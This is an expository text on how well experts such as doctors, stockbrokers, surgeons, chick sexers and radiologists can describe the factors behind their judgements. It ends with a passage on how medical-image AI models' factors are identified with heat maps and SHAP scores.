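In an early study of professionals, *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (1968), Slovic worked with two young stockbrokers, each with about three years' experience. Broker A chose the minimum set of factors he would need to know about a company to recommend its shares. There were 11, including the company's near-term prospects, dividend yield and profit margin trend. Slovic gave each factor two possible values, such as high and low, and combined them into 128 invented companies. Each broker spent nine hours or more rating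 how strongly he would recommend buying or avoiding the shares. Broker A had recruited Broker B because he thought they chose stocks in similar ways, but their ratings had a correlation of only .32.

Each broker then divided 100 points among the 11 factors. Broker A's points were very close to the weights Slovic had calculated, and Broker B's were less close. But this result depends on how Slovic measured importance. One measure was how far the average rating moved when a factor changed from one value to the other. Near-term prospects moved Broker A's average rating by 2.17 points and the company's performance over the past year moved it by 0.43, so near-term prospects were about five times as important on this measure. The other measure was the share of the variation in the ratings that each factor explained, which depends on the square of those movements. Near-term prospects explained 33.4%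 of the variation and past performance explained 1.3%, so near-term prospects were about 26 times as important.

Neither broker's points came close to the second measure. Slovic suggested that this is a reason to prefer the first measure for anyone who expects experts to have some insight into how they weight factors. That may be a reasonable way to choose a description of how experts judge. But the match with the first measure is then weak evidence of insight, because anyone who chooses the measure this way has already assumed that experts have it.

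The 1968 study also shows how a simple set of weights can make an expert's account of his judgements look less accurate than it is. Only six of Broker A's 11 factors had a significant effect on his ratings by themselves. Four of the other five affected how he interpreted another factor. For instance, he preferred a high dividend yield when profit margins were falling and a low one when they were rising. The fifth, the number of shares outstanding, had no detectable effect of either kind. An equation with one fixed weight per factor would have suggested that he was wrong about all five.

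Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed the research on stated and fitted weights in 1971. According to Nisbett and Wilson, most of the studies involved stockbrokers or clinical psychologists, with the psychologists diagnosing patients from personality test scores. Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that the experts had poor insight, because every study that allowed the comparison had found "serious discrepancies" between stated and fitted weights. Nisbett and Wilson thought this was fair, but they were struck that almost every study had also found some correspondence. This was almost the only evidence they could find, outside experiments on simple learning, that people report accurately on what influences them.

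Harries lists other studies with much the same result. People tend to understate the importance of their few major cues and overstate that of the minor ones. In a study by Summers and colleagues, 98% of the students said they had used all four available cues, but only 26% had. Kirwan and colleagues studied how 89 doctors assessed arthritis patients. For 49 of the doctors, weighting every cue equally predicted their judgements better than using the weights they had stated.

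Harries's own research involved 35 family doctors in and around Plymouth, England. They saw 130 invented patients on a computer, each described by 13 cues, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. Most did a second task on preventing migraine, and some did one on hormone replacement therapy. After each task, they rated from 0 to 10 how much each cue had influenced their decisions.

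On each task, an average of about four of the 13 cues significantly affected a doctor's decisions. The average correlation between stated and fitted weights was .66 for cholesterol, .69 for migraine and .67 for hormone therapy. These correlations are respectable, but they conceal large errors about particular cues. For the 33 doctors with usable results on the cholesterol task, some of the figures were:

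| Cue | Doctors who said it affected them | Doctors whose decisions it significantly affected |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 33 | 31 |
| Diabetes | 30 | 22 |
| High blood pressure | 31 | 8 |
| Family history of heart disease | 30 | 7 |
| Evidence of hardened arteries | 27 | 6 |

These counts exaggerate the problem somewhat. With 130 cases and decisions this variable, an estimated weight below about .14 would not usually be statistically significant, so some doctors who said that a cue mattered a little may have been right. But many doctors said that such a cue mattered a lot. On average, the doctors rated family history 6.2 out of 10 and cholesterol level 8.7, but the average fitted weights were .06 for family history and .38 for cholesterol.

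The doctors' errors were mostly overestimates of a cue's effect. Cues they rated low almost always had little effect, while cues they rated high sometimes had a strong effect and sometimes almost none. An evaluator can therefore put more trust in a doctor's low rating of a listed cue than in a high one. This may not hold for influences that nobody lists, such as the position of the stockings in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment.

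Inconsistency explains some of the doctors' scatter but probably not their over-rating. About ten months later, most of them judged the first 30 patients again. Their two sets of decisions correlated .71 for migraine but only .35 for cholesterol. If unstable weights were the main reason doctors misdescribed them, they should have described their migraine decisions much more accurately than their cholesterol decisions, but the difference was small.

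The doctors also did not differ significantly in how much they misjudged their weights on the cholesterol task, but they over-rated some cues much more than others. This suggests that they shared beliefs about what ought to matter. Harries also predicted what each doctor would have decided by following either the stated or the fitted weights, and measured agreement between doctors on a scale from 0 to 1. On the cholesterol task, the doctors would have agreed more if they had followed their stated weights (.62) than their fitted ones (.46). The same was true for hormone therapy, but not for migraine. Experts can therefore agree more about their reasons than about their decisions, and agreeing on reasons does not show that they act on them.

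### Looking something up and using it

Harries suspected that the doctors were reporting what they had paid attention to. In a test of this idea, 30 of them judged the last 100 patients from the cholesterol task again, and the computer hid each cue until the doctor pressed a key. The typical doctor looked up between six and seven cues per patient, although an average of about four affected the doctor's decisions.

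The published version, *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (Harries, Evans and Dennis, 2000), found that the information the doctors looked up resembled the weights they had stated but not the weights fitted to their decisions. The researchers think the doctors may know how much attention they pay to each cue but not how much that cue influences their decisions.

A doctor might check every patient's blood pressure, think about it each time, and never prescribe differently because of it. The doctor could truthfully say "I always consider blood pressure", and a listener could easily mistake this for a claim that blood pressure affects the decision. A radiologist who says where they look on an X-ray is also describing their attention. Only changing the image would show whether what they see there affects the diagnosis.

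The doctors had stated their weights months before the computer recorded what they looked up, so memory of what they had looked up cannot fully explain the match. A lasting habit, or a belief about what a good doctor should check, could have shaped both. In the thesis, Harries found support both for the idea that doctors' statements reflect their attention and for the idea that the statements reflect an ideal that also guides their attention. The comparison in the thesis covered only 19 doctors, because Harries left out ten whose weights appeared to have changed since the first study and one whose decisions the equation described poorly.

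The factors people attend to sometimes match those that influence their judgements. Pizzo, Fosgaard and colleagues (2022), in *Information acquisition and cognitive processes during strategic decision-making*, tracked the eye movements of 18 professionals from science-based industry and 26 students as they rated 30 possible research collaborations, each described by 16 attributes. As the task went on, participants concentrated on some attributes, and this selective attention was associated with their ratings. In both groups, the attributes that influenced ratings were also consistent with those participants later ranked as important.

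### Remembering the rules

Experts who state their weights correctly may not have learned them by introspection. Nisbett and Wilson point out that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers study how they are supposed to make decisions. A clinician learns, for example, that a high score on a test's schizophrenia scale indicates serious illness. If clinicians follow that rule and later repeat it, their stated weights will match the weights fitted to their judgements. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that such experts could have stated accurate weights before seeing any of the cases. They expected the same of admissions officers, car mechanics and anyone else whose profession has rules about which conclusions to draw from which facts.

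Harries describes a study by Luckett and Hirst that fits this explanation. The task had an official system of weights, and participants' stated and fitted weights correlated between .76 and .86 on average, higher than in any of Harries's three tasks.

To separate memory of rules from self-knowledge, Nisbett and Wilson proposed what they called "causal theory controls". Researchers would collect the expert's stated weights as usual, but they would also do at least one of the following:

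- ask for the weights before the expert sees any cases
- ask the expert what weights an average, ideal or particular colleague uses
- ask the expert what weights they were taught to use

The researchers would then measure how much adding the expert's report to the answers to these other questions improves their predictions of the fitted weights. If a stockbroker's account of a neighbouring broker predicts the stockbroker's own judgements as well as his account of himself does, his account of himself is no evidence of introspection. These controls work like the observer comparison, except that most of them ask the expert the question an outsider would be asked.

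Reilly and Doherty used something close to the first control in a 1989 study that Harries summarises. Forty students assessed jobs and rated the importance of 19 cues before and after the task. The earlier ratings correlated .20 with the students' fitted weights, and the later ratings .44. General beliefs about jobs therefore do not account for everything the students reported, and the students seem to have learned something by making the judgements. But they may have learned it by noticing what they chose, as an observer could, and students have fewer taught rules to rely on than professionals do.

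Harries points out that an accurate report of an expert's weights is useful whether it comes from introspection or a good guess. But if the expert bases the report on a rule, the evaluator learns little that they couldn't get from a textbook. The report will also be wrong wherever the expert's judgements no longer follow the rule, and the expert may have no way of noticing.

### A worked example

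In an invented example, a doctor decides how strongly to recommend a cholesterol drug to each of 100 patients, who differ on four cues. Researchers fit a regression to the decisions and scale its weights to total 100. The doctor then divides 100 points among the cues. A colleague with the same training does the same, without having seen any of the doctor's decisions. The colleague is asked only how a doctor would weigh these cues.

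| Cue | Fitted weight | Doctor's statement | Colleague's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 70 | 40 | 50 |
| Blood pressure | 5 | 30 | 20 |
| Diabetes | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Family history | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Each column has an average of 25. The doctor's points differ from that average by 15, 5, −5 and −15, and the fitted weights by 45, −20, −5 and −20. The correlation is the sum of the products of these differences, divided by the square root of the product of their sums of squares:

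$$r = \frac{(15)(45) + (5)(-20) + (-5)(-5) + (-15)(-20)}{\sqrt{500 \times 2850}} = \frac{900}{1194} \approx .75$$

This is slightly better than the average for Harries's doctors, but the doctor gives blood pressure six times its fitted weight and ranks it second, when it is tied for last. Readers given only the correlation would miss this error and might conclude that the doctor has good self-knowledge. With only four cues, a correlation this high is also weak evidence, since unrelated sets of weights would reach .75 about one time in eight by chance.

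Correlation also ignores how evenly someone spreads the points. A doctor who stated weights of 34, 21, 24 and 21 would have a perfect correlation with the fitted weights, because the differences from the average follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. But those stated weights treat the four cues almost equally, while the doctor's decisions depend overwhelmingly on cholesterol. Evaluators should therefore look at the weights themselves as well as the correlation.

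The colleague's statement correlates .97 with the fitted weights, compared with .75 for the doctor's own statement, so someone who knows nothing about this doctor in particular describes the doctor's decisions better than the doctor does. The two statements differ on only two cues, cholesterol level and blood pressure, and the doctor's is further from the fitted weight on both. Since the colleague did better using only common medical knowledge, the doctor's .75 is not evidence of introspection.

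A model that imitated this doctor's decisions perfectly would have the weights fitted to those decisions. An evaluator who compared the model with the doctor's statement would probably object that it gives blood pressure too little weight, although the doctor gives it just as little.

### Whether the method is fair to experts

Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes this kind of research as comparing two attempts to recover a model of the judge, one by analysing their judgements statistically and the other by asking them. A mismatch could therefore come from an error in the statistical model rather than in the expert's explanation.

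Regression is least reliable when cues are correlated. If nearly all the overweight patients in a study also have high blood pressure, a doctor's decisions will look much the same whichever of the two the doctor uses, and the regression may give the weight to the wrong one. This cannot explain much of the over-rating in Harries's study, because no two cues on any task had a correlation above .2. But keeping the correlations low also produced patients unlike those the doctors usually see, and the doctors may have stated weights that suit their usual patients. Consistent with this, according to Harries's summary, *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992) found closer agreement between stated and fitted weights when the cues were realistically correlated than when they were uncorrelated. The participants were students judging possible room-mates.

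Fitted weights also depend on which cases the researchers include. Harries kept cholesterol levels within a range where the decision was not obvious. Over a wider range, cholesterol would probably have had an even larger weight, even though the doctors' thinking would have been the same. A doctor who says how important cholesterol is "in general" may have a different range in mind.

A linear equation may also misrepresent people who follow simple rules. Suppose a doctor never prescribes a drug to anyone with a certain allergy, and three patients out of 100 have it. The allergy settles those three decisions, but its fitted weight will be small because it makes no difference to the other 97. If the doctor calls the allergy extremely important, the small weight will make the doctor look wrong, even though it measures a different kind of importance. Morris and colleagues found much better self-knowledge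 than earlier researchers, partly because they allowed for such rules. Slovic's Broker A shows that experts also combine cues in ways that fixed weights miss.

Harries reanalysed some of the data to test this objection and rejected it as an explanation for the over-rating. If doctors had been following consistent rules that the equation could not represent, some of them should have made the same decisions twice while fitting the equation badly, but none did. Doctors whose decisions fitted the equation well also over-rated cues. The objection is therefore less convincing for these doctors, but it could still apply to experts who rely more on rules or combinations of cues.

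The problem could also be that people are asked for numbers. Cook and Stewart tried seven ways of asking people how much weight they gave each factor in decisions about university applicants, including dividing 100 points among the factors and comparing them in pairs. The choice of method made little difference. According to Harries's table, the stated weights explained between 72% and 76% of the variation in decisions with three factors, and between 49% and 58% with seven.

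All seven methods required people to produce the weights themselves, and recognising them may be easier. When Reilly and Doherty showed participants the weights of everyone in the study, the participants picked out their own far more often than expected by chance. This suggests that people know more about how they judge than their stated weights show.

Harries, Evans and Dennis gave 32 family doctors a similar test. The doctors were no better at identifying the weights they had stated than the weights the researchers had fitted to their decisions. If the doctors knew only the weights they had stated, those should have been easier to recognise, so the result gives some support to the idea that they knew more than they stated. But Harries's thesis rejects the view that the doctors had good insight and merely could not state it. Recognising a set of weights also takes less knowledge than describing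 it in full. A doctor who knows that they rarely prescribe for smokers might recognise their own chart from that one bar without knowing what the other twelve should look like.

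## What experts know but leave out of their explanations

An explanation can mislead through omission rather than confabulation, when the reasons it gives are true but incomplete. For example, a radiologist who cites a white patch on an X-ray may have relied on it, but may also have relied on the texture of the whole lung without mentioning it. An evaluator who treats the radiologist's answer as a complete list could reject a model for using lung texture, even though the radiologist uses it too.

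The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. For example, people can pick out a familiar face from thousands but usually can't say how they recognise it. Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, which people show in skilled performance but cannot fully state. Nisbett and Wilson reversed his phrase for the title of "Telling More Than We Can Know", because their participants gave reasons they had no way of knowing to be true. The same explanation can leave out things the expert knows and include reasons the expert has no way of knowing to be true.

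### Why practice makes a skill harder to describe

Beginners often follow instructions they could repeat if asked. With practice, the separate steps merge and need less attention. *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, 2008) describes this as a change from declarative knowledge (facts a person can state) to procedural knowledge (knowing how to do something). A surgeon who has made this change works faster but notices fewer of the steps.

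Experts also come to recognise situations that beginners have to reason about. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) adopts the psychologist Herbert Simon's account of intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation brings stored information to mind and that information supplies the answer. The paper cites an estimate that chess masters can recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns. A master who sees a good move immediately has no chain of reasoning to report. They can still explain why the move is good, but may have worked out that explanation afterwards.

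Klein had earlier studied commanders of firefighting crews. He expected them to compare two possible plans, but they usually thought of only one and imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. A commander could probably describe that mental rehearsal, but would find it harder to say what brought the plan to mind, since people are often unaware of the cues that trigger an intuition.

### Steps that surgeons left out

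The education researcher Richard Clark and his colleagues have measured how much surgeons omit when they describe an operation. In a 2008 study, Sullivan, Clark and colleagues filmed three surgeons as each taught a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. All three had a reputation as outstanding teachers. The researchers asked them to think out loud and be as thorough as possible.

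Afterwards, a researcher went through the recordings and interviewed the surgeons in detail about what they had done and decided. The researchers used these interviews to list 26 essential steps and a set of decisions, then counted how many of these each surgeon had mentioned while teaching.

| | Steps for which the surgeon said what to do | Steps for which the surgeon said how to do it | Decisions mentioned |
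|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Sullivan and colleagues conclude that the surgeons had "literally lost access" to some of what they did. But the list came from interviews with the same three surgeons, which counts against the strongest version of this claim. The surgeons could evidently supply much of the missing knowledge once someone asked the right questions.

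Practice may not explain some of the omissions. The list of steps includes obtaining the patient's consent and lubricating the instrument, which a surgeon might consider too obvious to mention. One decision, which kind of wire loop to use for removing growths, may not arise if the patient has no growths. The researchers also acknowledge that a harder case might have prompted the surgeons to say more, and that only one person analysed the interviews.

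*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes a similar study of an emergency operation to open the airway through the neck. The researchers drew up the list of steps with three additional surgeons, so it did not depend only on the three teachers they were testing. The teachers still omitted an average of 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In interviews, they described 20 of the 46 items on the list without prompting. Prompting raised this to 31, which left 15 items missing.

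In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert an emergency shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury, into the main artery of the thigh. Surgeons who described the procedure unaided left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. The one surgeon who had a structured interview gave a much fuller account, but one surgeon is weak evidence of how much the interview helped.

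An evaluator most needs to hear about a surgeon's decisions, because a trainee or a camera can see what the surgeon's hands do but not why. But *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education* warns that clinicians who cannot recall their automatic decisions may fill the gaps with faulty assumptions when they teach.

### A rule for sexing chicks

An outsider can sometimes put into words what an expert has left unsaid. Egg producers need to separate male and female chicks soon after they hatch. Professional sexers do this by glancing for about half a second at the bead, a tiny bump inside the chick's vent. They sort up to 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98% accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that expert sexers say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide.

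For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Biederman and Shiffrar watched and interviewed a man who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. They showed him 18 photographs of chicks and asked him to circle the part that mattered in each. When they compared the circled areas, they noticed that the bead was usually rounded outwards in males and flat or pointed in females. They sketched these shapes for him, and he agreed that the shapes distinguished the sexes.

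The researchers then tested the rule on people who had never sexed a chick. These people classified the 18 photographs, and then half of them spent about a minute reading a page that explained where to find the bead and what shape to look for. Everyone then classified the photographs again in a different order. Those who had read the instructions improved from 60.5% correct to 84%, while the others fell from 59% to 54%. Five professional sexers averaged 72% on the same photographs.

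The novices had not become better than professionals at the actual job. The photographs over-represented rare and difficult types, and professionals normally handle a live chick, so they can change the pressure on the bead to make its shape clearer. The novices had also learned nothing about how to hold a chick or expose the bead.

The novices' mistakes are more informative about how the professionals judged. Across the 18 photographs, the novices' accuracy correlated only .21 with the professionals' before instruction but .82 afterwards, so the two groups then tended to find the same photographs difficult. Since the novices were now using the shape of the bead, the professionals probably were too. Altering the shape in the photographs would have tested this more directly.

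The sexers could put some of this knowledge into words. They said they looked at the bead, and some already described males as "round" and females as "pointy". But none remembered seeing simple diagrams like the ones in the novices' instructions. They had learned by sexing live birds that an expert then checked, and they said they matched each bird to one of many types.

Biederman and Shiffrar think sexers need to know individual types for the rare cases in which the usual difference in shape isn't visible. The rule therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the skill. Novices' success with the rule is still good evidence that the shape of the bead predicts sex, whether or not the sexers described their own thinking accurately.

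### What radiologists detect in half a second

Some expert knowledge is harder to put into words, even for researchers who study it. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies how people search images, told the radio station WBUR (2016) that radiologists often say they "just know it's bad" when a scan appears. He and his colleagues tested this by showing radiologists mammograms for half a second.

Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016), in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, had radiologists rate each image on a scale from certainly abnormal to certainly normal. When an image showed a whole breast, the radiologists also marked where they thought the abnormality was. The researchers measured detection with a statistic called $d'$, which in its simplest form is

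$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of abnormal images that the radiologist calls abnormal, $F$ is the share of normal images that the radiologist calls abnormal, and $z$ converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A $d'$ of 0 means that the radiologist cannot distinguish the two kinds of image.

In the experiment with single breasts, the radiologists' average $d'$ was 1.16, equivalent to flagging about 72% of the abnormal images and 28% of the normal ones. But they did no better than chance at marking the location of the abnormality. Their $d'$ was still 0.59 when the image showed the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one, so they were responding to something other than a visible tumour.

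The researchers tested two explanations a radiologist might give. One was a difference between the left and right breasts, but radiologists could still detect abnormality when they saw only one breast, or a pair from two different women. The other was breast density, but other radiologists' density ratings barely correlated with the abnormality ratings.

In another experiment, the radiologists did much better when they saw only the fine detail of each image than when they saw only its coarse pattern. They even did slightly better than chance (average $d'$ between 0.33 and 0.40) with patches that contained no tumour and covered about an eighth of a breast each. If eight such patches gave independent information, together they would give a $d'$ of about 0.9 to 1.1 ($\sqrt{8}$ times as much), which is close to the result for a whole abnormal breast. Evans and colleagues think the radiologists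 had learned a statistical property of the tissue as a whole, but they could not say exactly what it was.

Researchers still disagree about whether radiologists really have no idea where the abnormality is. Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018), in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, point out that a result no better than chance does not prove that readers have no information, and that scoring a near miss as wrong hides partial knowledge. They showed 160 mammograms to 12 experienced readers for either a quarter of a second or a full second. The readers did have information about location, and many of the clicks that missed a mass were still roughly in the right area. But half of the masses were easy to see, whereas Evans and her colleagues had mostly used subtle abnormalities.

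The objection also does not explain the results for healthy breasts, where there was no mass to find. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* suggests that there are probably two kinds of first impression, one that directs the eyes to a particular place and one that comes from the whole image. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer*, tested 23 radiologists on earlier mammograms of women who later developed cancer. Consistent with the second kind of impression, they report that radiologists can detect signs of abnormality before any overt sign of cancer appears. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, also found that radiologists did better than chance, but describe the signal as weak.

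The signal is too weak to diagnose anyone. Only about 0.3% of women who attend screening have breast cancer, so if radiologists flagged 72% of the abnormal images and 28% of the normal ones, fewer than one in a hundred of the women they flagged would have the disease. The experiments show that a radiologist can respond to something predictive without being able to name it or point to it, but they do not show how much this first impression affects a diagnosis after a full examination. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression* describes how measurements of whole images can predict these impressions, which may eventually help researchers describe the signal.

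### Getting experts to say more

How much an expert leaves out depends partly on how the evaluator asks. The simplest method is to interview the expert about how they usually judge a certain type of case. This can recover rules, definitions and the main things the expert looks for. But the expert may answer such a general question from a textbook or a causal theory instead of from their own judgements.

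Researchers can use statistics to estimate how much weight experts give each cue, without asking the experts to explain their judgements, but only for the cues the researchers include. If nobody suspects that tissue texture matters, for example, they won't include it in the equation.

#### Asking about particular incidents

In the critical decision method, an interviewer asks an expert about one remembered incident in detail. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter used it in a 1993 study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, which Kahneman and Klein describe. The nurses could recognise babies who were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. When the researchers asked about specific babies, the nurses described a range of cues, some of which had not appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite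 of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse relying on general medical knowledge would have misread them. Researchers later confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and used the findings to train new staff.

*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) explains the steps of the method in a study of a different condition, a dangerous bowel disease of newborn babies. Militello interviewed 19 nurses for up to two hours each. Each nurse first recalled a baby she had correctly suspected of having the disease. The nurse and the interviewers drew a timeline of what happened. They then went back over it, and the interviewers asked what she had noticed, thought and done at each point where her view of the baby changed. The interviewers also asked about a false alarm and a case the nurse had missed, so the nurses were less likely to describe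 only their successes.

Nursing textbooks often listed the signs of the disease without separating early from late ones, and they concentrated on the abdomen. The nurses organised the signs more usefully. One or two early signs, such as a swelling abdomen, made them mildly suspicious, and they began to look for signs of infection elsewhere, such as a change in colour or activity. If they found these too, they usually told a doctor or a senior nurse. A late sign, such as a discoloured abdomen or absent bowel sounds, meant the baby needed immediate attention.

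A list of factors leaves out how an expert relates them to each other and to earlier observations. *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing*, a review of studies using that method, concludes that nurses look for patterns of subtle cues over time and compare a patient's present state with an earlier one. An expert who only says "colour" leaves out why it matters, which is that it has changed since the morning and the abdomen is also swollen.

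However, the method still relies on memory, and detailed questioning can produce confabulation as well as knowledge, as it did in the choice blindness experiments. Militello also found few differences between highly experienced nurses and those with less experience. She suggests two years of nursing may be enough to learn the relevant strategies. Or the nurses, like Harries's doctors, may have been partly reporting shared beliefs about what ought to matter.

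#### Thinking aloud

Thinking aloud relies less on memory because experts report their thoughts while they work. The psychologists Ericsson and Simon made the main case for it in *Protocol Analysis* (1984). They argued that people can accurately report whatever they are attending to at that moment, provided that they say it without trying to explain it. They considered reports made from memory after the task less reliable. Asking people for reasons during the task can change how they do the task, because they have to search for those reasons.

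The method is weakest for the most practised parts of a skill. Ericsson and Simon accepted that experts who recognise an answer immediately may have no intermediate thoughts to report. The surgeons in Sullivan's study omitted many decisions even while thinking aloud, but they were also teaching, which is a different task from simply voicing one's thoughts.

In *GPs' decisions on drug treatment for patients with high cholesterol values*, Backlund, Skånér and colleagues (2004) used the method with 20 Swedish family doctors. Each doctor read six patient cases on a computer, each revealed gradually over six screens, and then decided whether to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. The researchers reminded doctors to speak if they were silent for more than 10 to 15 seconds. They then sorted the doctors' statements by the information each one referred to and whether it favoured the drug, counted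 against it or did neither.

Only one of the six patients smoked. The doctors made 21 statements that treated his smoking as a reason to prescribe and 10 that treated it as a reason not to. Smoking raises the risk of heart disease, which favours treatment, but the patient could also quit instead of taking a drug. Being overweight divided the doctors in the same way. One prescribed for a patient partly because he was overweight, while another said, "I would like him to reduce his weight first". They disagreed much less about medical conditions. Diabetes, for example, was given as a reason to prescribe in 24 statements and as a reason not to in two.

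The figures for smoking count statements, and one doctor could make several. The statements also concern a single patient, so the figures do not show how common each view is. But they show a weakness in comparing lists of factors. Two doctors could both list smoking as an influence even though it pushed them towards opposite decisions, and a model that used smoking would seem to agree with both.

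Thinking aloud was less useful for showing how much each factor mattered. The most common kind of statement repeated information from the screen, which shows that the doctors noticed it but not that it influenced their decisions. The balance of favourable and unfavourable statements differed significantly between doctors who prescribed and those who didn't in only two of the cases. Backlund and colleagues think they probably had too few statements for each patient to detect more detailed differences.

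The doctors also rarely mentioned rules. Swedish guidelines recommended a numerical estimate of risk for four of the six patients, but only two doctors referred to one. The others may not have used such estimates, or they may have been unsure of the figures and preferred not to mention them.

### When to trust a judgement that nobody can explain

If even careful questioning leaves gaps, an evaluator needs another way to decide whether an expert's judgement is good. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, and Klein had studied experts whose intuitions worked, but they agreed that an intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain cues that predict the outcome. The expert must also have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback, but does not have to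 be able to name them.

Chick sexers meet both conditions. A chick's anatomy predicts its sex, and sexers could settle a disagreement by cutting the bird open. One hatchery in the 1960s paid them one cent for each chick they sexed correctly and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so anyone less than about 97% accurate would have lost money.

Screening mammograms contain predictive cues too, but radiologists get poorer feedback. A radiologist who reads 2,000 screening cases a year would see only about six cancers if 0.3% of the women had the disease, and might not learn of a missed one until much later, if at all. Share prices lack predictive cues because the market quickly takes account of any useful public information. Kahneman and Klein therefore see little reason to trust a trader's intuition about a particular share, however experienced the trader.

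Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had intuitions about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues but didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

Confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions. People cannot reliably tell whether their own intuition comes from skill or from a misleading association, and they can feel confident because the evidence is consistent, even when it is flimsy. An expert may also be skilled at one task but not at another that seems similar, so a good record on the first is not enough to justify trust on the second. Auditors, for example, may judge ordinary accounts well but be much worse at spotting fraud.

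The conditions apply to an expert's judgement, not to the expert's explanation of it. Slovic's Broker A described his own weights fairly accurately, but by Kahneman and Klein's argument there is little reason to think those weights could predict share prices. The chick sexers were almost always right, although they could explain only part of what they did.

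## How a model's factors are identified and scored against an expert's

An evaluator can ask an expert for reasons but has to work out an image-reading neural network's factors from its calculations or answers, because programmers don't choose those factors. Identifying a program's factors was easier when programmers chose them. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, gives the example of ImageChecker, a program for reading mammograms that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 1998. Its developers programmed it to look for two patterns: clusters of at least three bright spots, which suggest tiny calcium deposits, and lines radiating from one point, which suggest a mass.

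### Heat maps

Researchers make heat maps with attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. They give the method a trained model, one image and the answer they want to explain. The method scores every pixel or region, and each score determines the colour of that part of the map.

Some methods use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed very slightly. In the simplest version, the score of pixel $i$ is

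$$s_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output for image $x$. Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used methods, applies this idea to a later stage of the network that represents larger patterns, so its maps are coarse.

Occlusion methods hide one part of the image at a time and record how much the model's output changes. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022) did this with three-dimensional lung scans, hiding blocks that measured four units on each side. For a scan of 128 units on each side, the model must run 32,768 times to produce one saliency map.

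Both kinds of map can miss factors that duplicate each other. Suppose a scan shows two tumours and the model would diagnose cancer from either. Hiding one leaves the diagnosis unchanged, so neither gets a high score, even though the model would not diagnose cancer if both were hidden. A gradient can fail similarly when the model is already almost certain, because slightly changing a tumour barely changes the model's output.

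A map can also look sensible without depending on anything the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers to erase what it had learned. Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. But maps from some other methods, including guided backpropagation, barely changed, because they mostly traced edges in the image. A radiologist might approve of such a map because it outlines a tumour, but the map would look almost the same if the network had learned nothing about cancer.

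Even an accurate heat map marks only a location, as in the X-ray example, and experts may disagree about what is there. Gandomkar and colleagues showed 36 radiologists the heat maps for 20 lung scans and asked them to describe the highlighted areas as they would in a report. The radiologists marked 41 areas but agreed on the basic label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", for only five (12%). The standard for agreement was apparently strict, since average agreement ranged from 50% to 72% depending on the type of case.

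The maps alone would not have exposed the model's false alarms either. In the benign scans the model had called malignant, most of the radiologists described the highlighted areas as nodules. They also used some words that suggest cancer, such as "lobulated", more often for these scans than for the benign scans the model had classified correctly. If 36 radiologists can describe the same highlighted area differently, a match between a heat map and the place an expert points to is weak evidence that the model and the expert use the same factor.

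One way to avoid this problem is to build a model that has to use named factors. A concept bottleneck model first estimates features that a doctor would recognise, such as whether a mole is asymmetrical, and then makes its diagnosis from those estimates alone. DeGrave had not seen any such models in clinical use.

### Feature scores

Other models take a list of named inputs, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Researchers often explain their predictions with SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which they also apply to images. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and divides the difference between that and the prediction for one case among the inputs. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, give the formula for the share of input $i$ as

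$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\left[f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S)\right]$$

Here $F$ is the full set of inputs, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$, and $f(x_S)$ is the prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are known. If the inputs are revealed one at a time, the formula gives the average change in the prediction when input $i$ is revealed, taken over every possible order.

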